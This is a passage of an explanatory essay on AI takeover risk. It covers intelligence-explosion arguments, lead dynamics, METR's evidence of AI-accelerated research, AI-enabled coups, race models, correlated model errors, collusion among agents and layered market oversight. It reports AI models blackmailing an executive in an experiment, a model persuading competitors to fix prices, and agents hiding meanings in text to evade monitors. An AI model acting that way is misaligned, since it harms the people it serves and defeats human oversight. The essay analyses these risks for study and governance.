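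Sudden failures of ordinary software show how disruptive a shutdown can be. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. An official who expected similar damage from switching off an AI system would want to be very sure the alarm was real, and might spend hours checking.

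People can also become attached to a system they could easily replace. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o. Users still had the newer model, but so many complained that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it available until the following February. OpenAI would presumably have held firm if it had regarded the situation as an emergency, but nobody did.

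The remedy is to prepare long before anyone needs to switch the oracle off, so that doing so causes little disruption. A city could run its services without the oracle for one day every month, much as hospitals test their backup generators. It would also have to keep paying engineers who could check a bridge design themselves, even in years when the oracle made no mistakes, though a mayor looking for savings would probably cut those engineers first.

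OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop its most advanced work when it has to. The pause in August 2026 lasted two weeks, and the one in September lasted eleven days. After the first, OpenAI said a significant number of jobs were still on hold until it could move them to better-protected systems. Both pauses mainly affected research, so OpenAI bore most of the disruption. No one has yet tried to switch off an AI system for two weeks while hospitals depended on it.

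## Could one system gain a decisive advantage over everyone else?

People who depend on a machine can still overrule it if they accept the consequences, but nobody can overrule Brown's machine, because it has power over everyone within seconds of its first answer.

The best-known argument that a real machine could gain a decisive advantage quickly comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An oracle could contribute to this just by answering questions, because people could ask it how to build a better version of itself.

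### From better answers to control of the world

Good's explosion produces a very clever machine, which isn't the same as a powerful one. For an oracle and its owners, the rest of the route might go like this:

1. The owners ask the oracle how to improve it, make the changes and ask again.
2. They ask the improved oracle for new technology, such as better chips and medicines.
3. They sell what they have made and spend the money on more computers.
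4. They use the technology and the money to build weapons or defences that no rival can match.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. Supporters of the doctrine have suggested that this advantage could come from swarms of drones, cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, or missile defences good enough to end nuclear deterrence.

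AI companies already sell their systems' answers and use the money to buy computers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

Building a weapon can take much longer than working out how to build it. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in a few pages that a fairly small lump of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The first atomic bomb test came more than five years later, after the Manhattan Project had employed over 100,000 people. A superintelligence might find quicker methods, but somebody would still have to build the factories. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because an attacker who knows about a software flaw needs only a computer to exploit it.

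Bostrom argued in 2014 that the answer depends largely on how quickly AI goes from human ability to superintelligence. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If the transition to superintelligence took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at once. If it took a week, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second had started. That project might then have a decisive strategic advantage, and could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

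A system with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it to take over. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because its leaders didn't want to. Bostrom thought a machine might be less hesitant. Governments worry about what they could lose, their officials disagree, and a leader who already has plenty may see little point in having more. None of this would necessarily restrain a machine if more resources always helped it achieve its goal.

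### Hanson's case for many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a single project is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. He and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson argued that general ability comes from a huge number of mostly small improvements, which many different people and companies make and then sell, copy or leak to each other. He therefore expected a project that tried to do everything itself to fall behind projects that traded.

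One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help people build better tools. In one afternoon in 1968, it demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If such tools could put one small group ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's group had an excellent chance. Instead, many of his staff left for Xerox, and other companies made fortunes from his ideas.

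Yudkowsky replied that the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but people have been to the Moon. He took this as evidence that a few changes to a design can matter enormously, and argued that an AI could make such changes to itself, which neither chimpanzees nor Engelbart's engineers could do. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and within three days could beat the program that had defeated one of the world's best players. Hanson thought one board game was weak evidence about general ability.

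The record since then supports Hanson on how AI improves. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance now falls by about two-thirds each year, largely because of many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

Hanson's argument also needs those changes to spread between developers, and the evidence on this is less favourable to him. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study how fast its research was going, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving other developers a roadmap. Many small improvements could still give one company a large lead if it kept them to itself.

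### Do ideas run out faster than machines improve?

Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion itself in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement tends to take more work. Keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in what computers can do, as in chess and weather forecasting.

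He adds that one slow step can hold up everything else. Suppose AI does 80% of the work of research instantly, but the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. Research then goes five times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI will speed it up until somebody shortens the waiting.

Ord sets out a formula from recent economic models that shows what the disagreement turns on. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If the computing power is fixed, doubling A is like doubling the number of researchers. Then

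dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k sets the overall speed. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles, and growth becomes explosive. If the values are swapped, the growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling.

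Even if Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, an explosion could therefore still happen if the supply of machine researchers grew even faster. Both numbers are hard to measure. The formula also describes more work from the same computers, which needn't mean deeper thought. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

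When λ is larger than β, the formula makes A infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and he shows that it would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. In a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But engineers need time to make a new chip or train a new model. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, A never becomes infinite, although it can still grow faster than any exponential.

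### The arithmetic of a lead

The type of growth determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two developers improve at the same steady exponential rate, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and one is six months ahead. The leader's capability is always 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times the rival's. When the leader's machine can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, the rival's can do tasks that take about eight and a half. Six months later the rival's machine can do the 27-hour tasks, and the leader's capability is still about 3.2 times greater.

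Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so that x′ = x². The solution is x = 1/(T − t), where t is the time in months and T is the month when x would become infinite. If T is 12 for the leader and 13 for the rival, the leader is ahead by a factor of (13 − t)/(12 − t):

| Month | Leader's capability divided by rival's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.17 |
| 11 | 2 |
| 11.9 | 11 |

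The rival stays one month behind all year. Halfway through, the two look almost equal, and someone checking then might conclude that neither could ever dominate the other.

A lead can keep widening even if capability stays finite. Suppose each new model always takes three months to build, and its capability equals the previous model's capability plus the square of that capability. Starting from 1, the capabilities are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A rival one model behind trails by a factor of 2, then 3, 7 and 43.

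These figures measure capability, not power. A company whose AI is 3.2 times as capable doesn't have 3.2 times as many drones, and a country with the better AI could still lose a war to one with more factories. But a small lead might be enough to find a critical software flaw. Even "3.2 times as capable" has no settled meaning, because nobody has a scale for AI with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer (Lewis 2026, *General capability*).

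### Which kind of growth is happening?

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

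In early 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months, a figure Amadori and colleagues cite. Under x′ = x², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling had taken seven months from March 2025, the next would have taken three and a half, and the horizon would have become infinite in May 2026. Growth on this measure clearly isn't accelerating that fast, but a milder acceleration would fit the figures quite well.

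The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, because people take very different amounts of time to do the same task. An error as large as those differences would make a horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

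Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves, including a hyperbola, which x′ = x² produces. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That looks more like a one-time speed-up than continuing acceleration. But the early part of a hyperbola is hard to distinguish from slower-growing curves, as the table above shows.

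METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

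In informal polls, Anthropic employees with the best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying the model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the two figures needn't conflict. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job would take about half as long. The work that AI didn't speed up would be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

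There are several reasons to be careful with METR's result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up on the same index was 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models but only 1.4-fold for all developers' models together. This difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals, but METR suggests more ordinary explanations, such as that the company's earlier scores were too low.

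METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in this finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

Work inside the companies suggests a longer wait. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is a rapid improvement, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks while METR was measuring horizons of up to 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading.

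Current models seem particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A machine that can write code but can't tell which experiments are worth running would still need people to choose its work.

### Will the bottlenecks bite, and will rivals keep up?

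Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending on them grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms multiply the result by about 3. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for ever. Developers might also run out of good training data, although systems could generate more by practising in simulations. More advanced models might need so much computing power that few copies could run at once, and any tasks that still required people would slow down the rest.

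Each of these obstacles could turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Genewein and colleagues don't know when that would happen. The timing matters because everyone else can catch up once the leader's progress levels off. But the plateau might be far above human ability, and a few months there before anyone else arrives might be enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

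For now, the leading AI models are quite close in capability. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models were on average about seven months behind American ones. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 1.8, and a seven-month lag to a factor of about 3.9. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

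The gap may be larger than such comparisons suggest, because they use released models. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three internal models that it hadn't released when METR reported on them. A company that stopped selling its best model and used it only for research could get further ahead without outsiders noticing.

Old abilities also become cheap very quickly. If the cost of computing a given task falls fourfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That would make a permanent monopoly on any particular ability very hard to keep. Falling costs help less in a conflict, where last year's best cyber-defence may be little better than none.

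### The people who own the oracle

The danger described so far would exist even if the machine were perfectly obedient. Armstrong and colleagues warned in 2012 that the first group with an oracle would hold immense power even if the machine wanted nothing. Honest answers would make the machine more useful to a would-be dictator, who could ask which generals would support a takeover.

Seizing power has always required the help of many people, who can refuse. In April 1961, four retired French generals took control of Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President de Gaulle appealed to the army in a broadcast that thousands of conscripts heard on transistor radios. Many refused to obey the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

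Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that looked neutral, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to their successors. Or a few people at a company or in a government could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup while everyone else had weaker systems.

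An oracle could plan a coup, but it couldn't replace an army, because somebody would still have to fire the guns. It might have told the French generals how the conscripts would react to a broadcast and advised them to jam the radio signal first. It could also have found flaws in the army's communications or drafted a different message for each officer whose support they needed. But the conscripts could still have refused to obey, so a pure oracle would probably be less useful to a dictator than the agents that companies are building.

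Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI not to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties and prevent any one person from controlling the most capable systems. They also want several institutions to be able to use those systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. For an oracle, a simple precaution would be to log every question in a record that its owners couldn't erase and that a court or parliament could read, though this would do little good if the people asking the questions already controlled the court.

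These precautions matter even if an intelligence explosion never happens. A coup requires an advantage over only one country, which is much less than an advantage over the whole world, and a government that commands an army already has most of what it needs.

### Why rivals might not wait

A state that expects a competitor to gain control of the world has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They expect rivals to prevent such a monopoly by sabotage. A rival might start by spying, then use cyberattacks to quietly spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centres. They hope this threat would deter everyone from trying to get too far ahead.

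How quickly a lead is growing affects how urgent an attack seems. If the leader will always be 3.2 times ahead, a rival loses little by waiting another month. But if the lead will grow from 2 times to 11 times in under a month, the rival may think this is its last chance to attack. The leader can anticipate this and might strike first to protect itself.

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could cause a war even if the fear is mistaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI is also much harder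 to measure than a missile arsenal, so two governments might honestly disagree about which was ahead.

A state might respond by racing instead of attacking. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which two states can each race or pause to work on safety. In a simplified version, the states are evenly matched, winning safely is worth 1 and coming second is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it is sure to come first but has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe worth −C. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so it is the better choice unless the catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

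If the winner shared enough of the benefits to make second place worth 0.3, pausing would be worth 0.65, and racing would be the better choice only if C were below about 1.3. This agrees with the full model, where racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level and the winner takes almost everything. But even a state that fears catastrophe enough to prefer a joint pause may race if it thinks its rival will, since pausing alone wouldn't stop the rival from causing the catastrophe.

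Attacking a developer's data centre could make matters worse. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad because Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. A developer whose data centre was bombed would probably have copies of its model elsewhere and a strong reason to continue its work in secret.

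## Would many systems be safer than one?

An obvious way to stop one system from overpowering everyone is to have many systems that keep each other in check. If one gives bad advice, another can point out the mistake. If one breaks down, the rest keep working, and a person who seizes one doesn't control the others. Countries divide power between courts, parliaments and ministries for similar reasons.

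It isn't always clear what counts as many, though. Brown's machine consists of the computers of ninety-six billion planets, yet it answers with a single voice. People who call a system centralised may be talking about any of the following:

- Hardware, meaning where the computers are. Brown's are all over the universe, so no fire or power cut could destroy them all.
- Ownership, meaning who controls the system and profits from it. Brown never says who owns his.
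- Decision-making, meaning whether one process determines what the whole system does. In Brown's machine, one apparently does.

The number of machines, owners and programs can vary independently. One company can own a chatbot that runs in twenty data centres and holds a million separate conversations. Ten hospitals can each own a computer and all follow the advice of the same program. Spreading out the hardware protects a system from accidents, but it also makes the system harder to switch off. Dividing the ownership makes it harder for one group to seize power, but it doesn't stop all the owners' machines from making the same mistake.

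### Many services instead of one machine

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes Comprehensive AI Services, the best-known plan for doing without a single superintelligent agent. Separate systems would each do a limited job, such as translating documents or designing aircraft. Together they could do anything a single general machine could, because one of the services would be to develop new services.

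Drexler uses translation to show that a system can know a great deal without having broad aims. To translate well, a program might need to understand chemistry, history and sport, but it still only turns one text into another. He expects AI to speed up AI research in a similar way, through separate programs that help engineers design other programs. The engineers could test each part separately, and no system would need to rewrite itself.

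Drexler also argues that an all-purpose agent would add little, because no single job needs every ability at once. That forecast has held up only in part. Companies do sell AI as a service, but by late 2026 one general model often does the translation, programming and planning, so ten services may be ten uses of the same model. Drexler doesn't claim that his plan removes the danger. People could use the services to build a dangerous agent, and the services might start to behave like one as they interact.

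In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that human-level general ability might first appear, without anyone planning it, in a network of limited agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In their example, an agent that has to produce a financial report asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

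The main reason to expect general ability to emerge first from a group of specialized models is cost. The most advanced models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will often prefer cheaper specialized ones, and shared communication standards let those models find and use each other. The cost argument still applies, although single models have become much better at long tasks since 2025, which makes it more likely that one model will reach general ability first.

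Experiments suggest that teams of agents do better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. In late 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately, without checking each other, multiplied errors about seventeenfold, while teams with a coordinator multiplied them about fourfold.

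A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed at first. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network has no release date, and a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make its existing agents much more capable as a group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Some members might be people doing narrow jobs for a network that sets its own objectives.

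In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue intelligence has always been social. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so the system was in a sense cleverer than he was.

Their evidence from AI is a study of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. On hard problems, these models produce something like a debate, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different points of view, though nobody trained them to do this. The researchers encouraged the debates directly and concluded that they help to explain why the models are more accurate. The result suggests that argument improves reasoning, but each debate took place inside one model, so a single machine that ruled the world could get the same benefit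 by arguing with itself.

Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to check each other as branches of government do. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for bias, and a court's AI might review risk assessments made by a minister's AI. This would work well only if the checking AI didn't share the faults of the AI it checked.

### Ten systems that each fail one time in ten

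Suppose the world has ten AI systems, and each has a 10% chance of failing badly. Whether this is safer than having one depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe, and on whether the failures have a common cause. In the table's middle case, there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten fail, and the rest of each system's risk is independent.

| | Risk if any one failure is fatal | Risk if all ten must fail |
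|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | 62% | 1% |
| All ten are copies and fail together | 10% | 10% |

If a single system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from ten independent systems depends on how many must fail. If one failure is enough, the risk rises to 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If all ten must fail, it falls to one in ten billion (0.1^10). Ten copies that always fail together are exactly as risky as one. When all ten must fail, a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes them all fail makes a catastrophe a hundred million times as likely as it would be with independent failures.

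Ten systems can be safer than one for some uses and more dangerous for others. If a city asks all ten to check a bridge design and stops work when any of them objects, it will build a dangerous bridge only if all ten miss the flaw. But a terrorist who asks all ten how to make a virus needs only one of them to give a helpful answer.

If a single objection stops work, and each of the ten systems independently objects to 5% of sound designs, together they will block about 40% of sound designs. The city may then switch to a majority vote, which gives up some of the protection.

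If ten companies are racing and skip some of their tests, each system's risk might rise from 10% to 20%. The chance of at least one failure would then be 89%. The chance that all ten fail would still be only about one in ten million if the failures were independent.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares their wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

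Some models share mistakes because they are related. Two from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99.8%. More accurate models also tended to share more of their mistakes, which suggests that better systems may not be better at checking each other. This trend may partly reflect the questions, though. The few that strong models get wrong are probably the most misleading ones, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

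*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives an example of how shared errors affect a vote. The 2026 study tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models must have pulled the vote down, but it would probably have done far better if the models' errors had been independent.

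At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%, or about one in 60. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been right only half the time.

If fifteen machines answer a question and only one is right, the correct answer helps only if people can recognise it. They can when the answer is a proof written in Lean, because a program will reject the other fourteen. For a legal question or a war plan, they may have little evidence except how many machines agree.

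Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong can also make the problem look larger than it is. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both are right on 70, each is wrong alone on 10, and both are wrong on 10, including 6 where they give the same answer. They agree on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, but they give the same wrong answer on only 6 of the 30 questions where at least one is wrong, or 20%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second kind of measure. This is more useful for a city that wants one machine to catch another's errors, because it also counts the questions where the machines disagree, and a disagreement would at least prompt somebody to look again.

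*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes make the same mistake with high confidence. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 science questions. The paper is weak evidence by itself because it covers so few questions and the overlap in one comparison wasn't statistically significant.

Two models that make the same mistakes on exam questions won't necessarily betray their users at the same time. But models from different companies have also shown the same harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's experiment with an invented firm, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all blackmailed the executive. Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models' failures probably aren't independent.

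Copying one system also makes economic sense. Drexler describes how self-driving cars can pool their experience, so that a thousand cars learn from a thousand days of driving every day. Each car accounts for only a thousandth of the cost of training. When one car makes an error, the manufacturer can correct it in all of them. But a faulty update, like CrowdStrike's, can also reach every car. For some purposes the cars are therefore one system, even though they have a thousand owners and make their own decisions on the road.

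### Could the systems collude?

Systems that make different mistakes might still collude against the people who rely on them to check each other. Drexler thinks designers could prevent this fairly easily among oracles. Collusion is easier for a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. He would therefore use many different systems, and reward some for proposing answers and others for finding faults. Each would get only the information it needed and keep no memory of earlier questions. A single honest critic could expose a deception, so it would succeed only if every critic took part.

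One objection is that superintelligent oracles might work out that others like them exist and coordinate without communicating. Drexler replies that they would also work out that some of the others are critics with a reason to expose them. In Sornwanee's model of debate, three machines all lied without having agreed to, but they had the same goals and information, which Drexler advises against.

Simple programs can learn to collude without communicating. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each set a price every round, saw its rivals' prices and learned by trial and error to increase its own profit. With two sellers, the algorithms made about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, though nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its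 price too, and then both gradually went back to high prices.

The extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Drexler is therefore right that adding competitors helps, but with four sellers the market was still far from competitive. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how to earn this extra profit in a very simple market, so one could doubt at the time that the result mattered much outside the laboratory.

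Language models are much quicker to reach prices above the competitive level. Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon did so, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its competitors to fix prices.

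In all these markets, collusion was profitable and no participant earned anything by exposing it. These markets are a good guide to what AI agents might do in ordinary business, but a poor test of Drexler's design, which rewards critics. Nobody has yet tested that design on systems clever enough to see why they might do better by keeping quiet.

### Harm that no system intends

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI services make restaurant reservations they may not need, to guarantee their users a table. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match demand that doesn't exist. Every system does its job, but hundreds of people can't get a table while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

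Trivedi and colleagues blame the way developers build AI. Developers train a system on a fixed collection of data and test it on fixed questions, as if the rest of the world wouldn't react to it. Once it is in use, people change their habits, organisations change their rules and other AI systems learn new strategies. The harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to break it. For example, if a service reliably found unbooked restaurant tables at six o'clock, its users would soon fill them.

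A superintelligence might predict these reactions, as a chess player predicts an opponent's moves. Trivedi and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that many situations have several stable outcomes, some much better than others. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and predicting other drivers perfectly doesn't settle which side a new country should choose. Groups need some process for settling on a good outcome, and a system that has learned only to do well by itself may never have taken part in such a process. That is a good reason to train and test systems together, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't learn to cooperate later.

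Real markets have already gone wrong in this way. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of American stock-market futures helped set off the Flash Crash. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, at one point trading 27,000 of them in 14 seconds, and prices collapsed. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the futures, but many individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

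*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two rescue robots search the same building. Conflict happens when their goals differ. Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. Making each agent loyal to its owner does not prevent any of these. For example, two perfectly obedient advisers might help their governments plan a war against each other.

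Nobody is clearly to blame for the empty tables, either. Each company can truthfully say that its own system broke no rule and that the trouble came from everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They also worry about a race to the bottom, because safety checks take time and computing power, and an agent that runs them may lose customers to one that skips them.

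### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping networks of agents inside a controlled market, with four layers of protection:

1. Market design. Every agent has a permanent identity that links it to a legal owner. It may have to put down a deposit, which it loses if it causes harm, and it pays a fee when its actions impose costs on others. If activity becomes abnormal, circuit breakers slow or halt trading automatically.
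2. Baseline agent safety. Before an agent can enter the market, it must meet minimum standards, such as resisting malicious instructions and stopping when an authorised person orders it to.
3. Monitoring and oversight. People and software watch for unexpected group behaviour, including clusters of agents that work together so closely that they might amount to a patchwork AGI.
4. Regulation. The law determines who is liable for harm, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and governments tax dangerous concentrations of computing power.

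The pause during the Flash Crash suggests that circuit breakers can work. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because the messages agents send each other are easier to read than the activity inside a neural network. The messages would be harder to interpret if agents learned to hide meanings in ordinary-looking text, a risk that Hammond and colleagues list under collusion.

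No layer has to be perfect, because if each independently missed one dangerous event in ten, all four together would miss only one in 10,000. Tomašev and colleagues note that the layers must mostly fail for different reasons. But several layers would probably rely heavily on AI to judge whether agents had kept to their contracts, screen their messages and watch the market. If the same model did all of this, one trick might get past every layer.

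Safety also conflicts with usefulness, because cutting a market off from the world completely limits both the harm and the business it can do. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve important actions before they take effect, but admit that a capable network could overwhelm those people with requests.

The proposal also restores a good deal of central power. Whoever runs the market could freeze an agent's assets, cancel its identity or stop all trading. The agents would belong to thousands of owners and make their own decisions, but a single operator could overrule them all. This might well be safer than having no operator, but it would give anyone planning a coup an obvious target.

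### Would people have any part in the balance?

Even if the systems kept each other in check, people might not benefit. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom remarked in 2012 that several AIs would not necessarily treat people any better than one would. Rival powers can restrain each other and still agree on how to treat everyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, for example, European governments negotiated rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state was represented.

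Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of the world without any system trying to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumers' spending makes up about 70%. The process might go like this:

1. AI does more and more jobs better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't.
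2. People earn less of the total income, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to voters.
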